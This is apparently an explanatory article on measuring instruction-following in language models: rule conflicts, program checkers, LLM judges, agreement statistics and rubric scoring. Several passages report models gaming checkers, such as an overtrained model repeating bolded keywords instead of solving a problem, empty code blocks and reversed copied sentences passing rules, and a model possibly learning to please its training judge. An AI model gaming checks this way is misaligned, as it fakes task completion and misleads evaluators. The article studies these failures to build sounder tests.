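Rules drawn at random often can't all be satisfied in one reply. Xu and colleagues marked six rule types that dictate the whole reply, such as answering with one of four options and no explanation, and never combined them with other rules. They also removed four types, including one that accepts only a list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order, so the reply can't address the topic.

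LexInstructEval uses a grammar to prevent some impossible rules. Each rule consists of the text to examine, a comparison and a value. Numerical comparisons work only with counts, so the program can't generate a rule requiring a sentence to be "greater than 5".

Vasileva's program checks whole sets of rules for conflicts. It always rejects nine pairs of rules, such as one requiring sentences to get steadily longer and another requiring them to alternate between short and long. Other conflicts depend on the values in the rules. Six sentences of at least ten words each need at least 60 words, so they can't fit into a reply of exactly 50. A reply also can't contain an acrostic on BRAVE if the letter "v" is banned.

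The program rejected about 32% of random sets of four rules and about 98% of sets of twelve. The rate climbs so steeply because the number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of rules. Four rules form 6 pairs, and twelve form 66. If each pair has the same chance p of clashing, and the clashes are independent, the share of sets of k rules that the program rejects is

1 − (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2)

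With p at 6.2%, this gives a 32% chance of conflict among four rules and a 98% to 99% chance among twelve. Real conflicts aren't independent, and some involve three rules at once, so the close fit is partly luck. Even so, a modest chance of conflict per pair is enough to explain the rise. Around 24 million of the 1.25 billion possible sets of twelve have no conflicts, and the program keeps drawing sets until it has enough of these.

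### What the filters leave out

A rule that clashes with many others rarely appears in a set of twelve. Tasks with twelve requirements therefore contain a different mixture of rules from tasks with four, and a difference in scores could come from the mixture as well as the number. Vasileva compared how difficult the rules in each group were on their own and found no significant difference in average difficulty (p = 0.96). Harder rules alone are therefore unlikely to explain why long prompts score worse, but the comparison shows little about the effect of losing variety.

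Some rules changed before they entered the pool. Vasileva considered requiring sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. That rule would have fixed both the number of words and the order of the sentences, so it conflicted with eight other rules. She replaced it with a looser version that conflicted with four.

Compatibility filters also remove the conflicts that real instructions contain. Ada's prompt has such conflicts and the museum can't replace it with another, so a filtered test would teach the museum nothing about how she follows her priority line.

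The filter in ComplexIF has a different bias, towards tasks that suit the model doing the filtering. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher, by up to 12 points, on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 kept than on those that GPT-5.4 kept. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.8 points lower.

The filter is also lenient, because it requires only one success in eight tries. A task that a model solves 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing. In an analysis of 1,168 of the finished tasks, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6. Passing the filter therefore shows that a task can be solved, but not that a good model can solve it on the first attempt.

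Knowing that a solution exists is still useful because it rules out checkers that no response can satisfy, like the one that couldn't count "#". One ComplexIF rule asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of their 62 attempts, which shows that the checker can be satisfied, even though the other 12 models failed all 369 of theirs.

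The filter can't detect a checker that is too lenient, since a lenient checker makes a task easier to solve. It also doesn't protect against later changes. After an update to IFBench's code, the stored solutions to three ComplexIF tasks no longer passed. Xu and colleagues kept the tasks and count them as failures for every model, so comparing scores requires knowing which version of the checkers produced them.

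### Can nonsense pass?

The main objection to these tests is that a useless reply can pass them. The dummy that earned marks on IFEval by answering "AAA" to everything was contrived, but training against checkers can unintentionally produce similarly useless replies.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of an overtrained model that was asked to solve a problem about pricing flowers in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never tried to solve the problem.

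Models also take shortcuts on tests they were not trained on. One of Vasileva's rules requires a set number of code blocks, and 82.4% of the replies that passed it contained empty ones. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Another rule requires the word counts of the sentences to read the same forwards and backwards, and 19.4% of the replies that passed it copied sentences in reverse order.

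Program-checked tests give exact verdicts that anyone can reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same checker on the same reply will get the same result, and if the checker has a loophole, they can find it in the code and close it. These tests don't have to measure usefulness as well, because an evaluator can measure that separately.

Pyatkin and colleagues removed the added rules from each prompt and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the reply answered what was left. It gave higher ratings to the replies a model had given before training on the checkers, although the trained model followed more rules. The researchers then added quality to the reward. A reply that passed the checkers gained an extra point if a second model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. The table compares the results, with AlpacaEval 2 as a test of general answer quality.

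| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for passing the checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for passing the checkers and for quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding answer quality to the reward restored most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined model's instruction-following as slightly lower, which seems to understate the drop on IFBench. Much of the original gain seems to have come from following the rules at the expense of answer quality.

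A quality check relies on a model's judgment, so it reintroduces some of the uncertainty that program checks were meant to avoid. Reporting the two scores separately keeps that uncertainty out of the exact one. Ada's evaluator could report how often she stays within 80 words and how often she does so while giving the right prices and hours. The reply "Good morning. I am Ada." would count only toward the first score.

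### Scores in late 2026

Leading models had already come close to full marks on IFEval, and small ones have now caught up. Liquid AI reports a score of 96.66 for its 1.7-billion-parameter model, LFM3-1.7B, on the model's page, according to the tracker LLM Reference. That was 0.1 points below the highest of the 151 scores on the tracker in November 2026. If the score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every rule, it failed about 18 of the 541 prompts. At that level, chance alone can move a score by about 1.5 points in either direction, and a few faulty prompts could account for much of the difference between two models.

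IFBench still separates models. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the test, published these scores in May, as measured by the independent organisation Artificial Analysis:

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

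Newer models have come out since then, so the top score may already be higher. The ranking also differs from rankings of general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index but about 20 points behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers put more of their training into coding and tool use, which does little for this kind of instruction-following. The gap may also exist because some developers have trained on similar rules. IFBench's 58 rule types were new to models in 2025, but the rules and their checkers are now public, as IFEval's were.

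Scores from different sources may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Liquid AI's *IFBench* documentation describes five attempts at each of the 300 prompts and reports loose scoring by prompt. Xu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B once and got 51.0% with strict scoring by prompt, 55.0% with loose scoring by prompt, and 58.4% with loose scoring by individual rule. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on a score near 45% is about 5.6 points either way. Repeated attempts reduce the error from variation between a model's replies, but not the error from having so few prompts.

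## Using a language model to judge each criterion

The judge that decides whether Ada sounds reserved is also a language model following instructions, so it can overlook or misread them in the same ways as the model being tested. The evaluator therefore has to test the judge too.

### What the judge reads and returns

A judge's prompt usually contains the conversation, the reply, the criterion and directions for answering. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for this kind of grading. The table shows the software's standard prompt, adapted to Ada's persona.

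| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The museum's system prompt and the visitor's request |
| Reply | Ada's full answer |
| Criterion | Is the reply polite and restrained, with no jokes, gushing or chatty greetings? |
| Directions | Judge this criterion alone, whatever the overall quality of the reply. Be strict about facts and flexible about wording. |
| Form of the answer | "Met", "missed" or "cannot tell", with one or two sentences that cite the reply |

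"Cannot tell" is for rare cases such as garbled text or a missing attachment. The evaluator decides beforehand whether to leave such a criterion out of the score, count it as missed or give it partial credit. A person can check the judge's explanation, though it may sound plausible and still have had little to do with the verdict.

This prompt contains both the evaluator's instructions and the museum's. The judge has to follow the evaluator's and only assess whether Ada followed the museum's. In *IF-RewardBench*, a test of judges, many judges favored the user's instructions over conflicting ones in the system prompt. A judge that did so here might fail Ada's composed reply because the visitor had asked for a list.

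The evaluator can also show the judge a reference answer. This helps most with facts, but Ada's criterion for prices and hours already contains the right figures. There are many ways to sound reserved, so a single reference for her manner could mislead the judge into treating every difference as a fault.

Giving the judge graded examples can improve its agreement with human graders, but it can also introduce errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' answers to chemistry questions, with and without five examples that a person had marked. With the examples, it agreed with the human graders on 80.7% of 819 verdicts, up from 78.0%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

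### One criterion per call or all at once

A judge can grade a whole rubric in one call or grade each criterion separately. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a sample from its 3,486 single verdicts, each consisting of an instruction, a real model's reply and one criterion. The paper also varies whether the judge explains its reasoning before giving the verdict. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on missed ones, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

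| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria at once, explanations first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, explanation first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge given a long list of criteria is more likely to overlook one, which is also how the models being tested fail. However, their test favours judging each criterion in a separate call. They kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, and took the correct labels from judges that had reconsidered those criteria individually and given reasons. The gain from separate calls is therefore probably smaller on an ordinary rubric.

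Separate calls with explanations also bring judges' scores closer together. When three judges graded one small model's replies with the whole list and no explanations, their scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With separate calls and explanations, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

The main drawback is cost. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $130 for 5,586 verdicts on long research reports. Each verdict cost about 4 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than 1 cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Ada's replies are far shorter, so each call to a judge would be cheap. Programs can check her word limit, exclamation marks and bullets, which would leave at most five calls per reply.

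### Agreement beyond chance

If two judges often disagree, at least one is often wrong. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 criteria, and each passes 90 of them.

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 86 | 4 |
| First judge fails | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But two judges that each passed 90% of criteria at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

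κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is only middling here, despite 92% agreement, because of the ten criteria that the first judge marked as failed, the second marked only six as failed, as the table shows.

Real judges produce similar figures. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B judge the same saved replies from 14 models. The replies covered 1,471 tasks with 10,003 criteria. Programs decided 2,044 of these criteria, and each judge decided the rest, taking all of a task's judged criteria in one call. Pairs of judges agreed on 92.7% to 94.5% of the judged criteria, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, so kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64.

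Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges agree more on the criteria that matter most, using reports by three AI research assistants. Experts had written 931 criteria and weighted each from 1 (a useful extra) to 3 (a core finding). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded every report.

| Weight of the criterion | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (useful extra) | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 80.9% | 0.57 |
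| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least on the extras, and they agreed no more on core findings than on supporting points. For the highest-scoring assistant, kappa on core findings was only 0.31. In a weighted score, a wrong verdict on a core finding changes the total three times as much as a wrong verdict on an extra.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost every reply meets a criterion. In the chemistry test, the judge agreed with the human grader on 93% of verdicts for one criterion, but kappa was 0 because a judge that passed every student would have agreed just as often. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports that, for one criterion, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for many ratings was only 0.52. Shergadwala regards the low value as a statistical artefact and prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1, which gave 0.996.

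That measure suits his purpose, which was to check whether a judge gives the same verdict each time. Testing whether a judge can recognise violations requires a sample with enough of them, and no statistic can make up for having too few. Ada's evaluator could add copies of good replies with one deliberate fault each, like those used to test the criteria.

### Consistent verdicts, inconsistent counts

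Shergadwala, who works at the business software company Workday, studied repeated verdicts on two invented writing tools for human resources, one for drafting performance reviews and one for drafting statements of career goals. Four models wrote 320 texts, and the same four then judged every text 90 times at the setting that makes a model's output least random. The judges were old by current standards and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

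On average, more than 99% of the repeated verdicts agreed. The justifications were much less stable. When a judge checked a word limit, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of its runs for the performance reviews and 30% for the career statements. But when it checked whether a review included at least two project examples, it gave the same main justification in 96% of runs.

An unstable word count does no harm if the text is far from the limit. If the limit is 200 words, a judge that counts 140 in one run and 150 in the next will correctly pass the text both times. The same judge could not reliably tell whether Ada wrote 79 words or 83, so the museum should use a program for that. Shergadwala recommends using programs for everything they can verify.

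His results on tone are harder to interpret. For subjective criteria, the share of runs with the most common justification ranged from 35% to 83%. But different justifications can be compatible. If a judge quotes "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next as evidence of energetic writing, both words may support the verdict. The study also measured only consistency, so a judge that passed every text for the same reason would have received a perfect score.

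### Violations that judges miss

Researchers need verdicts from people to measure how correctly a language model judges. *IF-RewardBench* used people and, where possible, programs to label 6,011 replies to 842 instructions. It compared these labels with the verdicts of general language models, and used a separate group of people to grade the replies as a baseline. The first two columns show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for recognising met and missed requirements.

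| Grader | Met requirements | Missed requirements | Ranking of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The judges recognised when a response met a requirement almost as well as people did, but they were much worse at recognising when it missed one. People also found missed requirements harder to recognise, so some of the errors probably come from ambiguous requirements rather than weak judges.

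The last column shows how well a judge ranks replies. One model wrote eight replies to each instruction. The researchers ranked one reply above another only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. People then discarded doubtful pairs. The score is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one and −1 if it reverses every pair.

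Even imperfect judges ranked replies better when they graded each requirement separately than when they compared whole replies. GLM-4.6, for instance, scored 0.422 when grading separate requirements and 0.270 when comparing whole replies.

Requirements about numbers and formats were the easiest to judge, while those about style and suitability to a situation were among the hardest. The judges also did worse on replies from stronger models, probably because the remaining faults are subtler. Grading may therefore not become more accurate as judges improve, if the models they grade improve at the same pace.

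Pan and colleagues found the same weakness with difficult single verdicts. They divided their collection into an easy set, where four judges agreed after a second look, and a hard set, where the four still disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard set, which is close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55.7% on the hard set, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%.

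OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had labeled the hard set, so o3's score partly reflects agreement with its own labels. People who graded 160 verdicts from both sets agreed with the labels on only 85% of them. The large differences between judges are probably real, but a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

Persona criteria were among the hardest to judge in the collection. GPT-OSS 120B judged 81.6% of them correctly, compared with 86.2% of all criteria, and two of the other three judges also did worse on personas than overall. This matters for Ada because her persona is the requirement the museum most needs a judge for.

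A judge that misses violations makes models look better than they are. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added as many as ten compatible rules from IFEval to the same basic requests. Programs could check every rule, and the researchers also asked GPT-4o to grade the replies. The table shows the share of replies that met every rule.

| Number of rules | According to the programs | According to GPT-4o |
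|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten rules, GPT-4o wrongly passed at least 44.4% of all replies, or 56% of those that broke a rule. These minimums assume that it passed every reply that followed all the rules. The same calculation for five rules gives 57% of the replies that broke a rule. The judge may therefore have been no worse at spotting a bad reply when there were more rules. Its score was more inflated with ten rules because more of the replies were bad.

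The inflation also hides most of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Scores fall by 36 points from five rules to ten when programs check the replies, but by only 16 when the judge does. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer judge would probably miss fewer errors. But any judge that passes a fixed share of bad replies will make the decline look smaller than it is.

### Length, order and self-preference

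Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language model judges comparing two replies tended to pick the longer one and the one shown first, and that they might also favor text they had generated. Grading one reply at a time avoids the bias toward the first reply.

The order of the options can still matter if the judge picks from a list of possible answers. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options on a set of 100 chatbot replies with several graded criteria. Without shuffling, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Order is less of a concern with a yes-or-no criterion, and an evaluator can check for an effect by swapping the two options.

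The same replies suggest that judges often miss padding. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 14 of the 20 replies labelled too brief but only 2 of the 14 labelled too wordy. This is a small sample, and a language model wrote both the replies and the labels. Even so, a museum that wants concise answers shouldn't rely on a judge to notice an unnecessary sentence unless the criterion explicitly mentions unnecessary sentences.

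Xu and colleagues looked for self-preference in GPT-OSS 120B, which was both a judge and one of the tested models. It scored its own replies 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. But it scored replies from Qwen3.5 4B, an unrelated model, 3.9 points higher than they did, and it scored strong models lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that it pulls all scores towards the middle, and they see no clear sign of self-preference.

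Claude Opus 4.6 also graded itself, and its scores are more suspect. It scored its own replies and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points above the other judges' average, and those of the other 12 models between 2 and 7 points above it. This could be bias towards its own family. But Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and their criteria, so Claude models may have understood better what each criterion meant. To tell which explanation is right, people would have to grade the criteria on which the judges disagreed.

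A related risk is that a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to score well with that judge without following instructions better. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model with rewards from Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash also graded the test, the model's average score on held-out prompts from AdvancedIF rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4 mini graded fresh replies, the gain was 0.023, too small to rule out chance. Both the replies and the judge had changed, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model had learned to write for Gemini's grading. Still, the final test of a trained model should use a different judge from the one used in training.

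### Why rankings survive better than scores

Some errors cancel out when the same judge grades two models. Suppose that a judge wrongly fails a share a of the criteria that a reply met and wrongly passes a share b of those it missed. If a model really meets a share p of its criteria, the judge will report

reported rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria a model meets and wrongly passes 30% of those it doesn't. It reports 88.5% for a model that really meets 90% of its criteria, and 82% for one that meets 80%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. In general, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the rate of wrong fails and b is the rate of wrong passes. The ranking stays correct as long as that factor is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for both models, which they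 aren't if the judge favours one model's style.

The three judges in Xu and colleagues' study fit this pattern. The average pass rate across the 14 models was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points, but the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

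Those correlations are so high partly because more than 20 points separated the best model from the worst, a gap that any reasonable judge can detect. The order was less certain where scores were close. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other two judges ranked it below. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 were only 1.8 points apart on average, and changing the judge can shift scores by much more than that. So if one laboratory reports 70% with one judge and another reports 74% with a different one, the two scores don't show which model is better.

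The three research assistants were harder to rank. Both judges put Gemini's assistant first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, but Gemini's lead was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). The judges gave the same ranking on only 15 of 65 individual questions. An average over many questions can therefore be trustworthy even when most of the individual results are not.

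Ada's museum can use a judge to show that one model is much better than another at keeping Ada reserved. It can't use the judge to show that she stays reserved in 95% of her replies, because that figure depends on how strict the judge is. It also shouldn't rely on a single verdict to decide whether a particular reply was acceptable.

### Using several judges and human checks

After moving countable rules to programs and clarifying the remaining criteria, the evaluator can try to improve the judge itself. Letting it reason is worthwhile, since GLM-4.6's ranking score in *IF-RewardBench* fell from 0.422 to 0.284 without reasoning. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge also helped GLM-4.6, which reached 0.484 with five votes and didn't improve with more. Voting barely helped the smaller Qwen 3 32B.

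One good judge can be more accurate than a panel of different models. On the chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch got 60.4% accuracy from Gemini 3 Flash alone and 57.1% from a majority vote of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy was 19.4%, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. A vote removes errors only if most of the voters are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes.

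A panel may be more useful for finding the verdicts that a person should check. Pan and colleagues compared four strong judges with two people on 506 difficult verdicts. The majority verdict was right 96.6% of the time when all four judges agreed, but only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. The best single judge was right on 79.9% of the disputed cases. In a second round, two more models read the judges' reasons and had to agree with each other. This round reached 85.4% on the disputed cases.

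The three judges in Xu and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on 90.2% of the criteria they judged. If Ada's judges agreed as often, a person would have to settle about one verdict in ten. The person should also check some of the unanimous verdicts, since the judges can all make the same mistake. Most of these checks should be of passes, because judges miss violations more often than they report ones that aren't there. If a person checks 100 unanimous passes at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all unanimous passes could still be as high as 3%.

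## Weighting criteria and combining them into a score

After judging each criterion, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. Two evaluators who agree on every verdict can still rank the same replies in opposite orders if they combine those verdicts differently.

The table compares Ada's wrong-price reply with two others. The untidy reply is "Good morning. I am Ada. We open from 10am to 5pm on Sundays! Our Tickets page lists these prices", followed by the two correct prices in bullets. It breaks the rules on exclamation marks, 24-hour times and bullets, and meets the other five. The bare greeting is "Good morning. I am Ada." It gives no times or prices, so the evaluator leaves out the rules on the 24-hour clock and on sources. The greeting meets five of the remaining six rules and fails only the one on facts.

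Suppose the museum gives a weight of 10 to correct prices and hours, 3 to naming the source, and 1 to each of the other six requirements, for a total of 19.

| Scoring rule | Wrong-price reply | Untidy reply | Bare greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 9/19 = 0.474 | 16/19 = 0.842 | 5/15 = 0.333 |
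| Weighted sum, minus 10 points for a false price | −1/19 = −0.053 | 0.842 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum, source counts only if the prices are right | 6/19 = 0.316 | 0.842 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum, zero if the facts are missing or wrong | 0 | 0.842 | 0 |

The untidy reply is the only one of the three that answers the visitor correctly, but it meets the smallest share of the criteria. Weighting the criteria moves it from last place to first.

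### Shares and all-or-nothing scores

Qin and colleagues score InFoBench by the requirement pass rate, which they call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = Σ rᵢⱼ / Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of criteria for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the reply met criterion j and 0 if it didn't. There is no partial credit within a criterion. If the instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one of them has two sentences, the reply scores 0 on that criterion.

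InFoBench's formula pools the criteria from all instructions, so instructions with more criteria have more weight. The hard set has 248 of the 500 instructions but 1,560 of the 2,250 criteria, which gives it 69% of the weight in the score. Calculating the share of criteria met for each instruction and then averaging those shares would give the easy and hard sets about equal weight. Either method is reasonable, but a report should state which one it uses.

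An all-or-nothing score, the basis of the task pass rate, multiplies a reply's verdicts together:

pass = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

All-or-nothing scoring suits work that a single mistake makes unusable. It is too crude for Ada, because an exclamation mark would fail a reply just as a false price would. A pass mark of 75% of her criteria doesn't solve the problem either, because the reply with the wrong price would pass and the untidy one would fail.

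Partial-credit scores and all-or-nothing scores can look alike. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports five medical tests on the same scale of 0 to 100, but two give partial credit and three count only complete successes. A model that scores 40 on one kind of test may be much better or worse than a model that scores 40 on the other.

### Weights and penalties

A weighted sum adds the weights of the criteria that a reply met and divides by the total weight:

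score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Ada loses the same weight for giving the wrong price as for giving no price. The wrong-price reply gets everything else right, so its weighted sum in the table is higher than the bare greeting's. But a visitor may believe the wrong price, while one who gets only the greeting will ask again. A penalty for false statements can account for this difference.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, works this way. Physicians wrote its criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is

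score = points of all the criteria it met / sum of the positive points

A negative criterion describes a fault, so a response that meets it loses points. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A user describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint is still bleeding despite treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommended fluids (+7) but gave no specific dose for the clotting treatment (0 of 8). It also failed to say at the start that the user should call for help (0 of 10), which triggered a penalty for not directing the user to emergency care (−10). On these four criteria, it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the total by 20 points because the rubric covers it twice.

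Evaluators differ in how they handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging. On HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, *InclusionMed* averages first and limits only the final mean to the reporting range. If one reply scores −0.5 and another 0.9, the average is 0.45 under the first method and 0.20 under the second. Raising negative scores to zero hides how harmful the worst replies are, which defeats much of the purpose of a penalty.

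Some rubrics make penalties so large that a reply can't easily earn the points back. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of summaries of clinical evidence, a summary loses 6 points for one fabricated citation and earns 5 for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, takes off 5 points for failing a safety criterion but only 1 for poor formatting.

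Most rubrics still list more things to include than things to avoid. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues that this rewards padding, because any extra sentence might meet another criterion and few criteria penalise it. It proposes raising the weight of each "avoid" criterion until a response that breaks it loses at least as many points as the extra material could gain.

HealthBench scores can also include a correction for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

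adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where ℓ is the length of the reply in characters and c is 0.0000784 for the hard subset of HealthBench. A reply of 4,100 characters, the average for the medical model KMed-31B, loses about 16 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1,700 characters and gains about 2. After the correction, KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.21. Working backwards from the lengths, KMed-31B must have been ahead before it, by roughly 42 to 39. A correction that reverses a ranking deserves as much scrutiny as the weights, since some long answers are long for good reason. Ada's rubric has a word limit, so the museum doesn't need one.

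### Gates, dependencies and bonuses

A gate sets the whole score to zero if a reply fails an essential criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train models that answer questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional, and their judge can give full, half or no credit. The reward is

reward = content gate × format gate × Σ wᵢsᵢ

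The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. The format gate is 0 if the reply loops repetitively or mixes languages. Each gate is otherwise 1. The gate is meant to stop success on additional criteria from making up for failure on essential ones, which a plain weighted sum allows. Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models rewarded only for correct answers, but the method changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

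A gate makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct prices, 5% of perfect replies will score zero. Judges are no more reliable on the criteria with the highest weights than on others, so a gate should use a criterion that is easy to verify, such as Ada's prices. A gentler option is to report serious failures separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this because its weights are nearly equal, and an average could hide a dangerous error.

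Other criteria matter only if the reply meets an earlier one. Suppose a visitor writes, "If you're open on Mondays, give me Monday's hours. Otherwise, give me Sunday's prices." If Ada chooses the wrong branch, correct formatting of the wrong information shouldn't earn credit. In ComplexBench, Wen and colleagues handle such cases with the formula

r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) for every criterion p that q depends on

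A criterion keeps its pass only if every criterion it depends on also passed. The final score is the share of criteria that keep their pass (r′ = 1). For Ada, this rule removes the wrong-price reply's credit for naming its source, which seems fair because the reply cites the Tickets page for a price that isn't on it.

Wen and colleagues compared three scoring methods with people's preferences on 500 pairs of replies. Scores with dependencies agreed with people on 61.4% of the pairs, scores without them on 57.4%, and a single rating from 1 to 10 on 51.2%. Including dependencies improved agreement by only about 20 pairs, and the best method still disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs.

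To guard against lucky guesses, they also wrote a group of versions of each conditional instruction, with different branches correct in different versions. A model passed the group only if it met every criterion in every version, so a model that always takes the first branch would fail. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with nested conditions.

The reward formula that Mehta and colleagues present with ComplexConstraints separates three kinds of criteria:

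reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

α and β set how much bonuses and penalties count. Missing a bonus doesn't lower the score, nor does avoiding a penalty raise it. If all eight of Ada's requirements are required criteria, stating a false price is also a penalty criterion, and β is 0.5, then the wrong-price reply gets 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375 and the untidy one keeps its 0.625. The museum could add a bonus for putting the prices on separate lines without bullets, because the visitor wanted a list.

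Mehta and colleagues set α and β to zero in their own instruction-following training, so the reward was the share of criteria met. In a single run, this training raised the share of criteria a small Qwen model met on unseen tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. That supports partial credit as a training signal but provides no evidence about the bonus and penalty terms. Partial credit helps training because a reply that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 15. An all-or-nothing score would give both zero, so the model would learn nothing from the difference. The public ranking of models uses the same rubrics with the all-or-nothing rule.

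### Where weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is to ask an expert who knows how much harm each failure does. The museum can decide that a wrong price is ten times as bad as an exclamation mark. But few people can say whether a criterion should have a weight of 6 or 7.

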